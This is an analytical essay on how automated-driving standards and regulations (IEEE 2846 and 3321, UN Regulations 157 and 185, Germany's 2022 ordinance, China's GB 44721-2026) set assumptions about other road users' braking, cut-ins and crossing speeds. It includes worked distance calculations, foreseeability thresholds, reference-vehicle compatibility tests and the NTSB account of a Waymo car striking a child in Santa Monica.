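A better method starts from how often drivers exceed a limit. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) presents one, developed at the Dutch research organization TNO to interpret a United Nations rule on automated lane keeping. It would also work for IEEE 2846, which shares the rule's phrase "reasonably foreseeable". Under this method, a situation is reasonably foreseeable if a driver is likely to meet it more often than a threshold $\varepsilon$, measured in occurrences per hour.

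Their data came from one car with three radars and a camera. Twenty experienced drivers each took it six times around a 50 km route of urban roads, rural roads and highways, for a total of 63 hours. In that time the vehicle ahead slowed down 1,300 times, or 20.6 times an hour. If $n$ is this hourly rate and $P$ is the share of cases that fall within the limits, the limits must satisfy

$$n(1-P) = \varepsilon$$

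If the designers accept one case outside the limits every 10 hours, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the limits have to include 99.51% of cases. If they accept one every 100 hours, the limits have to include 99.95%.

To find the braking rate that corresponds to such a percentage, the researchers need a curve that describes how often each rate occurs. They built it in two ways. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve on every observation and adds them all up, so it needs no prior view of the overall shape. Extreme value theory uses only the hardest braking, in this case the top 10% of cases, and fits a curve that theory recommends for the tails of distributions. With this approach, the limit on average braking is

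$$\bar{a}_{max} = u + \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{np}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\gamma} - 1\right]$$

where $u$ is the cut-off for the top 10% (1.18 m/s²), $p$ is 0.1, and $\beta$ = 0.36 m/s² and $\gamma$ = 0.051 describe the fitted curve.

De Gelder and Op den Camp calculated limits on the average braking over a whole manoeuvre, whereas IEEE 2846 limits braking at every moment. They assumed the speed falls along a smooth wave. If that means half a cosine wave, the peak braking is about 1.57 times the average. The table also lists these peaks and the safe distances they would give the ego vehicle in the earlier example at 30 m/s.

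| Cases outside the limit | Method | Limit on average braking | Peak braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 hours | Extreme values | 2.34 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² | 13 m |
| One in 10 hours | Kernel density | 3.01 m/s² | 4.7 m/s² | 40 m |
| One in 100 hours | Extreme values | 3.36 m/s² | 5.3 m/s² | 50 m |
| One in 100 hours | Kernel density | 5.41 m/s² | 8.5 m/s² | 82 m |

A stricter threshold lengthens the gap, and the choice of statistical method can also change it by a surprising amount. At a threshold of one case in 100 hours, two defensible methods applied to the same drives give gaps of 50 m and 82 m. This difference is larger than the difference made by assuming 6 rather than 10 m/s² in the first example.

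Part of the problem is that De Gelder and Op den Camp had 63 hours of recordings, while they estimate that a threshold of one case in N hours needs about N hours of data. They caution that the kernel method becomes imprecise beyond the most extreme observations, which is where its limit for one case in 100 hours lies. Extending the extreme-value curve beyond the data has better theoretical support, but that method normally handles only one property at a time. They also acknowledge that a method by Nakamura and colleagues, which assumes a particular type of curve with fixed ends, would have given different limits. They write that nobody can say objectively which result is better "because there is no objective truth".

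Both thresholds are illustrative, and the paper suggests a much lower one for large fleets. At a threshold of one case in 100 hours, a thousand cars that each drive 10 hours a day would together meet about 100 cases outside the limits every day. Most of those cases need not end in a crash, but the car's safety proof would not cover them.

Extending the extreme-value curve well beyond what 63 hours of data can support gives a rough idea of the effect of lower thresholds. The limit on average braking would be about 5.8 m/s² for one case in 10,000 hours and 8.9 m/s² for one in a million hours. For one in a billion, it would be about 15 m/s², which ordinary tyres could not deliver. As the threshold gets stricter, a designer therefore has to base the braking limit at some point on the physical limits that Koopman and colleagues describe, not on the statistics alone.

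The choice of threshold also matters for cars that cut in. With the kernel method, the smallest reasonably foreseeable gap at the moment of a cut-in shrinks from 3.14 m to 0.9 m between the two thresholds. The researchers limited several properties at once, and many combinations of limits exclude the same share of cases. A company could therefore assume larger gaps and compensate by allowing for slower cars, without changing its threshold.

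The data also have to match the conditions in which the car will drive. These drives followed one route, in daylight and good weather. A company that planned to drive the same route at night in the rain would need other recordings, or a good argument that these still apply.

### Deciding which collisions a car should prevent

The UN rule applies only to collisions that are both foreseeable and preventable. IEEE 2846 has no preventability test, but one would give a developer a reason to assume values less extreme than the worst imaginable case. De Gelder and Op den Camp call a collision preventable if a skilled and attentive human driver could avoid it, and they use a computer model to represent that driver. The model's reaction time varies around an average of 0.92 s, and it brakes at up to 6 m/s².

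In an initial 10,000 simulations of each type of situation, the simulated driver crashed 9 times when the vehicle ahead slowed down, 24 times when another vehicle cut in, and never when approaching a slower vehicle. A more efficient method, which concentrates on dangerous cases and then corrects for that focus, gave a crash probability of about 1 in 1,300 when the vehicle ahead slowed down and 1 in 490 when another vehicle cut in.

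They then called a crash in a given situation preventable if the simulated driver avoided it at least half the time. For example, if the vehicle ahead loses 85% of its speed at an average of 5 m/s², the driver can usually avoid a crash when that vehicle was initially travelling at 20 m/s, but not at 30 m/s.

These results depend heavily on the driver model, as the researchers acknowledge, and the model's crash rate looks unrealistic. In their data, the vehicle ahead slowed down 20.6 times an hour and other vehicles cut in 4.7 times an hour. Multiplying these rates by the simulated chance of a crash in each event shows that the "skilled and attentive" driver would crash about once every 39 hours, or about nine times a year when driving an hour a day. Either the simulated driver is much worse than a competent human or the fitted curves contain far too much hard braking, and perhaps both. A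 company that used this benchmark as it stands could call many avoidable collisions unpreventable.

If an automated car only has to crash less often than the human model overall, it may still crash in situations that a human would handle easily. De Gelder and Op den Camp leave open whether authorities and the public would accept that, and better simulation wouldn't settle the question. Requiring the car to match the human in every situation is closer to most people's intuition, but it would take longer to achieve. The researchers point out that a delay could lead to more deaths if imperfect automated cars were already safer overall.

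### The procedure in IEEE 3321

The working group's own advice on values, IEEE 3321-2024, came out on 28 April 2025, three years after the literature review and more than a year later than planned. Scott Schnelle of Waymo led the task force that wrote it. On its home page, IEEE describes the document's scope in three steps, which the example of the car and the parked van can illustrate.

The developer first identifies the scenario, the conditions in which the car will drive, and the road users who matter for safety. For a street with parked vans, the relevant IEEE 2846 scenario would be the one with hidden road users, although the standard sets it at an intersection. An earlier IEEE project description includes information about the roadway among the driving conditions. A street outside a school and a road through an industrial estate may therefore call for different values even if the vans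 and the speed limit are the same.

The next step is to decide which assumptions apply and update them as the scene develops. While the van hides the pavement, the car needs an assumption about how fast a hidden person may be moving. Once a person comes into view, the car can measure their speed and instead needs an assumption about how quickly they could speed up. A person standing still 2 m from the car's path needs 1.4 s to reach it if they can accelerate at 2 m/s², but only 0.8 s if they can accelerate at 6.45 m/s², the highest rate for crossing pedestrians in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*. When the person turns out to be standing still, updating the assumptions can let the car drive less cautiously, much as a change of micro-ODD would.

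Finally, the developer has to justify the values against a performance target. According to IEEE's catalogue entry, this means analysing the safety model's output in light of "different kinds of performance objectives of interest". In the example, the developer would try 1.8 m/s and 4.6 m/s and see how the car drives with each.

This is sensible, because a number like 4.6 m/s means little until somebody has seen how it affects the car's behavior. It also means the target largely determines the value chosen. If the target is never to hit a person who runs out from behind a van, the developer needs to assume 4.6 m/s or more, and the car will pass vans very slowly. If the target is to do as well as an attentive human driver, a lower assumed speed may be enough. If the target includes keeping up with traffic, the developer has a reason to lower the value further. IEEE's public descriptions set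 no target and no threshold for how rare an event must be.

The procedure therefore does not quite fit the definition in IEEE 2846, which bases reasonable foreseeability on how often a behaviour occurs. The number of people who run out from behind vans does not depend on how well an automated car can allow for them. A developer who tries 4.6 m/s, finds the car too slow and settles on 1.8 m/s may have made a reasonable trade-off between safety and usefulness, but would be wrong to justify the lower value by calling running pedestrians unforeseeable. To keep foreseeability separate from the trade-off, developers would need to record both how often people exceed the chosen value and how the car performs with it. IEEE warns, as it does for IEEE 2846, that following the recommended practice does not guarantee overall safety.

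## Assumptions about other drivers in regulation, 2020–2026

IEEE lets developers choose the numbers for their assumptions about other drivers, but some regulators have set numbers themselves. The earliest example is UN Regulation No. 157, the lane-keeping rule that De Gelder and Op den Camp set out to interpret. It dates from June 2020 and came into force in January 2021. The UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* lists 57 parties to it.

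The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems. These drive the car on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, and they ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023, published as UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h and lets suitably equipped cars change lanes. (UNECE is the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the talks on vehicle rules.)

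Under the general rule, a system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For several situations, the regulation also defines this requirement in seconds and metres per second.

### A car that cuts in

When a slower car moves into the ego vehicle's lane, the ego vehicle must avoid hitting it if the time to collision is longer than

$$\frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

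where $v_{rel}$ is the closing speed. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, measured here when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and a car doing 20 m/s cuts in, so they are closing at 10 m/s. The formula gives 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. The gap shrinks by 3.5 m in the 0.35 s before the ego vehicle brakes, and by another 8.3 m while it loses 10 m/s at 6 m/s². If the other car cuts in 12 m ahead, the ego vehicle must avoid a collision. At 11 m, it only has to reduce the risk as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

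Both numbers in the formula describe the ego vehicle. The assumptions about the other car are in the conditions attached to the rule, which require that it keep a steady speed and that its sideways movement have been visible for at least 0.72 s. Drivers who cut in often do so because they are about to slow down, for example for an exit. If the other car brakes at only 2 m/s² as it cuts in 11.8 m ahead, an ego vehicle whose response matches the formula exactly will still hit it at a closing speed of about 25 km/h.

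Governments and carmakers negotiated these figures. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*, an online index of the drafting papers, includes some on the cut-in criterion from Germany and from OICA, the international carmakers' association. A number in a regulation can therefore also reflect what carmakers thought they could achieve.

### Other limits in the same regulation

The regulation contains several more assumptions of the kind IEEE lists.

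| Situation | What the ego vehicle must allow for |
|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes | Braking up to that car's full performance |
| A pedestrian crosses in full view | A crossing speed of up to 5 km/h, when the ego vehicle is doing 60 km/h or less |
| The ego vehicle changes lanes in front of an approaching car | That car should not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² |
| The ego vehicle changes lanes and detects nobody behind | A car just beyond sensor range, 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower |

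The pedestrian limit of 5 km/h is lenient on manufacturers. It equals 1.4 m/s, which is below every average speed for people crossing at intersections in the sample from IEEE's literature review. The rule also excludes anyone hidden behind a vehicle. The rule does less harm on roads closed to pedestrians than it would in a town.

The last row in the table gives a complete assumption about a hidden road user, including a value. On a motorway with a limit of 130 km/h, the ego vehicle must allow for an unseen car approaching from behind at 160 km/h. Under the regulation, that car is assumed to brake at 3 m/s², starting 0.4 s after the lane change begins, and the gap between them must never be shorter than the distance the ego vehicle covers in one second. At 100 km/h, the ego vehicle therefore needs rear sensors with a range of about 81 m. Stuck behind a lorry at 60 km/h, it needs about 156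 m, so a car with shorter-range sensors has to stay in its lane.

On German motorways without a speed limit, drivers may legally go faster than 160 km/h, so even a law-abiding driver can break this assumption.

### The reference drivers

For situations without a specific rule, the regulation's benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, and an annex provides two computer models of such a driver as guidance. A collision counts as unpreventable if the simulated driver would have crashed.

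The driver in the first model takes 0.4 s to recognize a risk, another 0.75 s to start braking, and 0.6 s more to reach full braking of 0.774 *g* (7.6 m/s²). The driver in the second model responds after 0.75 s but brakes at no more than 6 m/s². Braking as hard as possible from 30 m/s, the first driver stops in about 103 m and the second in about 105 m, so the differences in response time and braking almost cancel out. The second driver also slows gently in anticipation when a gap is becoming too short.

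To do that, the second model needs a limit on how hard the other vehicle might brake, which the annex sets at 7 m/s². The model compares the two vehicles' stopping distances much as the RSS formula does, but without the term for the ego vehicle's acceleration. With both vehicles at 30 m/s, the simulated driver starts to ease off when the gap falls below about 75 m. Neither this annex nor the regulation's driving requirements mention RSS or IEEE 2846. Comparing stopping distances is basic physics, so the similarity doesn't show that the drafters borrowed from Mobileye.

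In at least one case, the system has to do better than the first simulated driver. At 60 km/h, the system is allowed to follow another car at a distance of 26.7 m. If that car brakes at 10 m/s², the simulated driver needs a gap of about 28.5 m to avoid a collision, so it hits the car at roughly 19 km/h. The system must still avoid the collision, because it has to cope with full braking by the car ahead. According to the annex, automated systems may prevent some collisions that are unpreventable by human standards.

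### The two precedents IEEE claimed

In its January 2022 slides, IEEE cited two passages from regulations as precedents for its approach and called them "the only 'assumptions' currently in regulation". One was the rule in Regulation 157 that any braking demand above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre. IEEE read this rule as defining what is reasonably foreseeable.

The passage does not support that reading. The 5 m/s² is the ego vehicle's own braking, and the rule only determines when the system has to treat its braking as an emergency. Two examples show how little it has to do with the other driver:

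- At 60 km/h and the minimum gap of 26.7 m, an ego vehicle that responds in half a second can avoid a car braking at 10 m/s² by braking at about 4.3 m/s². The car ahead has made an extreme emergency stop, but the ego vehicle has not performed an emergency manoeuvre.
- In the cut-in example, the other car never brakes at all, yet the ego vehicle may have to brake at 6 m/s², which does count as an emergency manoeuvre.

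A company that assumed a leading car would brake at no more than 5 m/s² would probably violate the regulation, which requires the system to cope with the leading car's full braking performance. The annex includes a 5 m/s² figure for the leading car, which IEEE did not cite, but this is the deceleration at which the first simulated driver notices that something is wrong.

IEEE also overlooked a better precedent, the cut-in rule in UN R157, which sets conditions on another driver's behaviour. A clarification paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* shows that the rule was already in the original regulation.

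The other passage IEEE quoted came from a draft German ordinance, and it does limit what other drivers are assumed to do. The final version is the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the German transport ministry's ordinance on approving and operating autonomous vehicles, which took effect on 1 July 2022. Under the ordinance, when an autonomous vehicle predicts how others will move, it assumes that moving vehicles can brake at no more than 10 m/s².

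This is the first assumption on IEEE's list, with a specific value. The draft that IEEE quoted said a developer "can" assume this limit for vehicles in front, but the final text drops that wording and covers all moving vehicles. A company has little room to assume 6 m/s² instead, because the federal motor transport authority may issue an operating permit only if the vehicle complies with this paragraph. A permit from another EU country is valid in Germany only if that country's authority applied an equivalent standard.

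The value is cautious because it is slightly more than 1 *g*, a deceleration that Koopman and colleagues thought most cars could not exceed. A few cars could still brake harder than this value. For example, Koopman and colleagues' formula gives about 10.7 m/s² for a car with very grippy tyres (a friction coefficient of 1.0) on a 10% climb.

The paragraph gives no number for anything else, so a developer still has to decide how fast a pedestrian might run or how far a cyclist might swerve.

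### The UN regulations of 2026

In June 2026 the UN adopted rules for almost every kind of automated driving, and these rely much less on fixed numbers. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and UN Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) dates the adoption of Regulation 185 to the session of 22–26 June. Adoption does not make the rules law everywhere, and Canada, for example, still has to write them into its own regulations, according to law firm Bennett Jones' summary, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

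The January draft's central requirement is that an ADS be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The manufacturer has to show this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this with a single "bright-line performance metric". In March, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, similarly explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

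Manufacturers are therefore likely to set their own limits on the behaviour they assume from other road users, and to justify them in their safety arguments. A manufacturer that assumes other vehicles brake at up to 8 m/s² would have to persuade an authority or its auditors that this limit is high enough. This is closer to IEEE's approach than to Germany's, with the important difference that someone outside the company examines the reasoning.

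Two other requirements affect how a company can choose values. According to Bennett Jones, an ADS can't rely on software that modifies itself by learning in real time. A car presumably could not change its own braking limit in response to recent traffic, although it could switch between limits its engineers had set in advance, as in the micro-ODD proposal. Manufacturers must also monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). This could help with the shortage of data that De Gelder and Op den Camp faced, since a fleet of a thousand cars can record more driving in an afternoon than their one car did in the whole study. It would help regulators only if the reports include how often other drivers exceeded the assumed limits.

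The benchmark driver is defined less precisely than in Regulation 157. A guidance document accompanies the two texts; it explains the requirements and suggests evidence but adds no obligations. In a proposal dated 31 May, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the United Kingdom suggested guidance that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the level of a competent and careful driver, taking account of national differences. They could use a reference driver or a "behaviour-based" approach. The summary doesn't define the second approach, which presumably means checking whether the car behaves as a careful driver would, for example by slowing down near a school, without simulating that driver's reactions.

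If the final guidance uses the UK's wording or something like it, a manufacturer can choose its own model of a careful driver, including a reaction time and a braking rate, and would therefore set part of the standard it has to meet. Li and colleagues' point about incompatible cars could also apply, since two manufacturers might meet the benchmark with quite different models of a careful driver.

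The UN's working party adopted the guidance in September 2026. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* records a further revision for November clarifying that a system driving in "real time" may combine its sensor data with other information such as maps. Final adoption of the guidance was proposed for 2027.

The session reports on the two regulations, the law firms' accounts and the summaries of the guidance do not mention IEEE 2846 or RSS. This suggests that neither was prominent in the negotiations, but it is only weak evidence that the regulations themselves omit them, because a footnote or annex could easily contain a technical reference that no summary would mention. Nothing in the summaries would stop a manufacturer from citing IEEE 2846 in its safety case.

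### China's mandatory standard

China issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory national standard specifically for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving systems, on 30 July 2026. Level 3 systems may ask a human to take over, while Level 4 systems can bring the car to safety without one. The standard requires these systems to perform no worse than a qualified and attentive driver. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a recommended standard from 2024.

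This benchmark closely resembles the UN's, probably by design. According to GlobalAutoRegs' session report, China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national regulation was based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions. IGARR's *China* (2026), a research institute's summary of the regulation's March version, lists a safety case, conformity tests, and extra requirements for Level 3 systems on expressways and for all Level 4 systems.

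Nothing in that summary refers to the earlier RSS-based group standard, T/ITS 0116-2019. The 2026 standard's chapters and annexes, as IGARR describes them, include no safety model or distance formula. The new standard's two known sources are its 2024 predecessor and the UN draft, and the Chinese alliance wrote neither.

The national standard could still include parts of RSS. Its chapter on the driving task might require a safe following distance, and drafters who wanted to calculate one could arrive at a formula like Mobileye's. The same combination of terms would be good evidence of influence, but a general duty to keep a safe distance would not, since traffic laws had such duties long before 2017. On the available evidence, the alliance's standard looks like a dead end, but a carmaker that had already adopted it could keep using RSS to help meet the national standard.

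Chinese policy may also raise the benchmark. A government plan issued in September 2026 sets a 2030 goal that the safety of vehicles with automated driving "substantially exceed that of human drivers", as translated in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. A system that only matches an attentive driver would not meet that goal.

### Fixed values, benchmark drivers and lists

A single crash shows how the three ways of regulating differ. The ego vehicle from the first example follows at 60 m because its designers assumed the car ahead would brake at no more than 6 m/s². If that car brakes at 9 m/s², the ego vehicle hits it at about 51 km/h.

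| Approach | Who decides how hard the car ahead might brake | Judgment on the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value, as in Germany | The regulator | Fails, because it had to allow for 10 m/s² and keep 90 m |
| Benchmark driver, using the first model in Regulation 157 | Whoever chooses the test situations | Fails, because the simulated driver needs only about 53 m to avoid the crash |
| List of assumptions, as in IEEE 2846 | The developer | Can conform, because its designers considered maximum braking |

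With a fixed value, an inspector can find a fault before a crash by looking up the number in the software or measuring the gap. Everyone also knows what everyone else is assuming, so one company's car is less likely to brake harder than another company assumed. But someone has to agree on each number, and regulators have done so for only a few situations. Koopman and colleagues' distances also suggest that a single cautious value reduces road capacity only slightly on ice but considerably on a dry motorway.

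A benchmark driver covers situations that the writers of a table did not foresee, and it accounts for the whole car. In the example, the ego vehicle could pass at 60 m with better brakes. The approach also works for software that learns to drive from examples and contains no explicit limit that an inspector could check. Chinese standards bodies were consulting in November 2026 on how to test such "end-to-end" systems.

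Using the benchmark still requires assumptions. The second driver model in Regulation 157 has the 7 m/s² limit built in. The result also depends on which situations the testers include, as it does in simulation tests built from IEEE's bounds. The ego vehicle in the example passes if they never simulate the car ahead braking harder than 6 m/s². The dispute about how hard that car might brake then becomes one about which tests to run, and outsiders are less likely to notice it.

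IEEE's list is the only one of the three that systematically identifies the assumptions, including those about cyclists and pedestrians that the German rule leaves open. Its weakness is that each company can choose its own values for them. A regulator could address this by requiring companies to disclose all their values, or by setting some itself, as Germany did for braking. It could also use a benchmark driver to check whether a company's values lead to acceptable driving.

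The UN may have a chance to try this. In November 2026, Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly asked for authority to start amending GTR No. 26 and Regulation No. 185. Under their proposed timetable, the working party would receive the first drafts by January 2028 and the last by January 2029.

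## Which disagreements the standard settles

Two engineers who disagree about whether an automated car drives safely may be arguing about any of five questions:

1. Which movements of other road users must the car's safety model consider?
2. What value should each limit take?
3. How rare must an event be before a designer may leave it out?
4. What must the car do, given those limits?
5. Who is at fault if it crashes?

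IEEE 2846 largely settles which movements to consider. It narrows the argument about rarity a little, and leaves values, driving behaviour and fault open.

### Movements, values and rarity

A company whose car-following model ignored braking by the car ahead would not conform to the standard, whatever its traffic data showed. The same applies to less obvious omissions, such as a cyclist's sideways wandering or the response time of the driver behind. Agreement on what to include is useful because a missing assumption is harder to spot than a bad one. A reviewer will probably object if a company assumes braking of no more than 3 m/s², but may not notice that it has no figure for the car behind.

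The agreement covers only the scenarios in the standard, though, and its list of assumptions is a minimum. Engineers can still argue about whether a particular street requires more assumptions, or whether a company has "considered" a movement that its designers looked at and set aside.

There are no set values for anyone to enforce, and two companies that follow IEEE 3321 can still arrive at different values if their performance targets differ.

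The standard narrows the argument about rarity. It defines foreseeability by how often something happens, so engineers have to discuss how many drivers brake at 9 m/s² rather than whether a good driver would. For the same reason, a company can't leave out pedestrians who cross against the signal just because they are breaking the law. But the definition sets no cut-off, so engineers can still disagree about when an event is too rare to matter.

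### Behaviour and fault

Companies that agree on every assumed value can still build cars that drive differently. Suppose two companies assume that the car ahead brakes at up to 8 m/s². One company's car keeps the 79 m gap that RSS requires, while the other's follows at 60 m and swerves onto the hard shoulder if the car ahead brakes that hard. Both companies have considered maximum braking, but the standard doesn't settle whether the swerve is acceptable, because the working group left out the ego vehicle's behaviour.

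RSS also used the values to assign fault, but the group dropped that rule along with the model. After a crash, a lawyer could still ask what value the company chose for each item on the list and why. Since the list includes braking by the car ahead, the company would struggle to claim that nobody had thought of it. But a court would need some other rule to decide whether assuming 6 m/s² for that braking was careless.

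### A crash between two conforming cars

Suppose the two cars from the opening example are both automated and were built by different companies. They are travelling at 30 m/s behind a lorry, 60 m apart. The rear car's designers assumed that a car ahead would brake at no more than 6 m/s². The lorry sheds its load, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s².

The front car stops after 3.75 s. The rear car speeds up slightly during its half-second response time and then brakes at 4 m/s². When the front car stops, the rear car is 21 m behind it, still travelling at 18 m/s, and needs about 40 m to stop. It hits the front car 1.4 s later at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h.

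Both companies considered maximum braking, so both can conform to the standard. The front car was driving between a leader and a follower, so its designers also had to consider the follower's minimum braking. If they assumed 4 m/s², they could have calculated that a follower 60 m behind would hit their car if their car braked harder than about 6 m/s². But braking more gently might have meant hitting the load, and the standard has no rule for choosing between the two collisions.

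If one company's automated car hit the back of another's, investigators could use the standard's list of assumptions to find the cause quickly. They would ask both companies about maximum braking and learn that the rear car's maker had assumed the car ahead would brake at no more than 6 m/s², while the front car's maker had built a car that brakes at 8 m/s². But they could not use the list to decide which company should have acted differently. The rear car's maker might produce traffic recordings in which hardly anyone brakes that hard, and the front car's maker might answer that its cars do so by design whenever something falls into the road.

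Limits based on recordings of driving can become outdated quickly. Human driving habits change slowly, but a company can change how all its cars brake with a software update. Li and colleagues point out in their work on compatibility that a single update can alter two million vehicles overnight. A limit that almost nobody exceeded in last year's recordings could then be too low.

### Testing against reference cars

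Companies keep their designs confidential, so a regulator can't easily check every pair of cars for a mismatch like this one. Li and colleagues at ETH Zurich intend their proposed reference-vehicle test to avoid this problem, because each company could run it alone. They call the reference vehicles the "seed" and consider the scripted cut-ins in UN Regulation No. 157 an early example of the approach.

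Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) has been classed as a behavioural contract: if every vehicle keeps it, all of them are safe together. This requires everybody to commit in advance to one way of resolving conflicts, which is hard to arrange with the human drivers already on the road. IEEE 2846 neither requires that commitment nor guarantees collective safety. It also has no procedure for assessing conformity, so an inspector would have no test to run even on a single car.

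The paper's driving example is a line of cars in one lane, with equal speeds and gaps, that differ only in how hard they brake and how fast they respond. The two cars from the crash fit this example if they no longer accelerate during the response time. Suppose the regulator publishes one reference car, which brakes at 6 m/s², and every car travels at 30 m/s, keeps a 60 m gap and responds in half a second. The car behind has the gap plus the distance the car in front covers while stopping.

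| Car in front | Car behind | Distance the car behind needs | Distance available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference car (6 m/s²) | Rear car (4 m/s²) | 128 m | 135 m | Safe |
| Rear car (4 m/s²) | Reference car (6 m/s²) | 90 m | 173 m | Safe |
| Reference car (6 m/s²) | Front car (8 m/s²) | 71 m | 135 m | Safe |
| Front car (8 m/s²) | Reference car (6 m/s²) | 90 m | 116 m | Safe |
| Front car (8 m/s²) | Rear car (4 m/s²) | 128 m | 116 m | Crash |

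Each car is safe with the reference car, whether it leads or follows, and with a copy of itself, yet the cars crash with each other. Li and colleagues attribute such failures to conflicting conventions. Cars that keep left are safe with each other, as are cars that keep right, but the two kinds can't share a road. In the line of cars, a convention consists of a maximum braking rate and a longest stopping distance, and infinitely many pairs are possible.

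Their remedy is to admit only "future-proof" cars, which don't depend on any convention that the reference cars leave undecided. For the line of cars, they derive the exact conditions. With symbols close to those of the safe-distance formula, a car is future-proof if

$$b \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le \max\left\{H,\; g + \frac{v^2}{2b_{lim}}\right\}$$

Here $b$ is the car's emergency braking, $t$ its response time, $v$ the shared speed and $g$ the shared gap. $B$ is the hardest braking of any reference car, $H$ is the longest distance any reference car needs to stop, and $b_{lim}$ is the hardest braking any car is capable of. A future-proof car therefore brakes no harder than $B$. It also stops within $H$, unless it could safely follow a car braking at $b_{lim}$.

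If $b_{lim}$ is 10 m/s², the car has to brake at no more than 6 m/s² and stop within 105 m. Both cars from the crash fail. The rear car could pass if its makers raised its guaranteed braking from 4 to 5 m/s². To pass, the front car could never brake harder than 6 m/s², even with a lorry's load on the road ahead. Koopman and colleagues' objection to capping brakes applies here too, because a strict cap prevents some rear-end crashes and causes others.

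The regulator can relax this cap by publishing more reference cars. If it adds one that brakes at 8 m/s², the front car becomes future-proof, but the rear car fails even the simple test because it would run into the new reference car. Li and colleagues prove a general result they call surprising: each addition makes it harder to be safe with all the reference cars, but never shrinks the set of future-proof cars and may enlarge it. If the regulator also adds a car that brakes at 10 m/s², the same cars pass both tests.

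Choosing the reference cars therefore also sets the value that companies must assume. If a regulator publishes a reference car that brakes at 10 m/s², every company has to allow for braking that hard, a requirement the German ordinance states in one sentence. The test is an improvement because it checks the whole car and not just a number in its software, but someone still has to decide how hard the reference car brakes.

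Companies could run the strict test without seeing each other's designs. In the line of cars, three experiments are enough: the new car behind a copy of itself, behind the reference car, and in front of the reference car. The tester has to measure the smallest gap in each, because recording only whether there was a crash loses much of the information. The paper's second example is a simulated warehouse with 256 types of robot. Of these, 38 worked safely and efficiently with copies of themselves, but the largest group in which all types could work together had five members. Robots that yielded to the left collided with robots that yielded to the right. If the warehouse tests gave only yes-or-no results, no sound test could admit any robot unless the choice of reference robots had already determined which convention to follow.

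The research is still far from giving road authorities a usable test. The example assumes a shared gap, but real cars choose their own, and the rear car would have avoided the crash by keeping 79 m. The reference vehicles must also be safe with each other, so a regulator could not simply use today's human drivers, who do crash into one another. Li and colleagues leave open how to select good reference vehicles and how to design practical tests. More complicated traffic usually has no simple formula like the one above, and computing which vehicles to admit is in general intractable.

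### What a shared list makes visible

Supporters of IEEE 2846 can fairly reply that it was never presented as a guarantee of compatibility, a pass mark or a definition of good driving. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, half of whose authors work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, divides the work of developing a car among several standards. Alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, ISO 34502 covers evaluation by scenario, UL 4600 covers the overall safety case, and IEEE 2846 formalizes the assumptions. On this view, it is a mistake to criticize IEEE 2846 for not defining safe driving, because it is only one part of a larger set.

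The better argument for the list is that it makes companies' choices comparable. One company might describe its caution as a time gap, another as a probability of collision and a third as the output of a neural network, but the list lets a reviewer ask all three for the maximum braking they assume in the same scenario, in m/s². In the two-car crash, the answers would have revealed the mismatch before anyone was hurt.

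This helps only if somebody asks and the companies answer, which IEEE does not require them to do. *Re-imagining ISO 26262* proposes a stricter rule for a different kind of claim, that a car can reach a safe state after a fault. Under this rule, the claim is incomplete unless the developer also declares the driving conditions, the type of fault, the time allowed, the success rate and its statistical uncertainty, so that others can reproduce or contest it. A similar rule for IEEE 2846 would require companies to publish each value with the conditions it covers and the rate at which other road users exceed it.

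### A child near a school in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an automated Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round its front and crossed "at a rapid pace" between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

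The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation five days later. Its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), describes the child running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB account is probably more accurate, because it came later and draws on video from the school and the car. The difference matters because a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time is a much stronger warning than one double-parked SUV.

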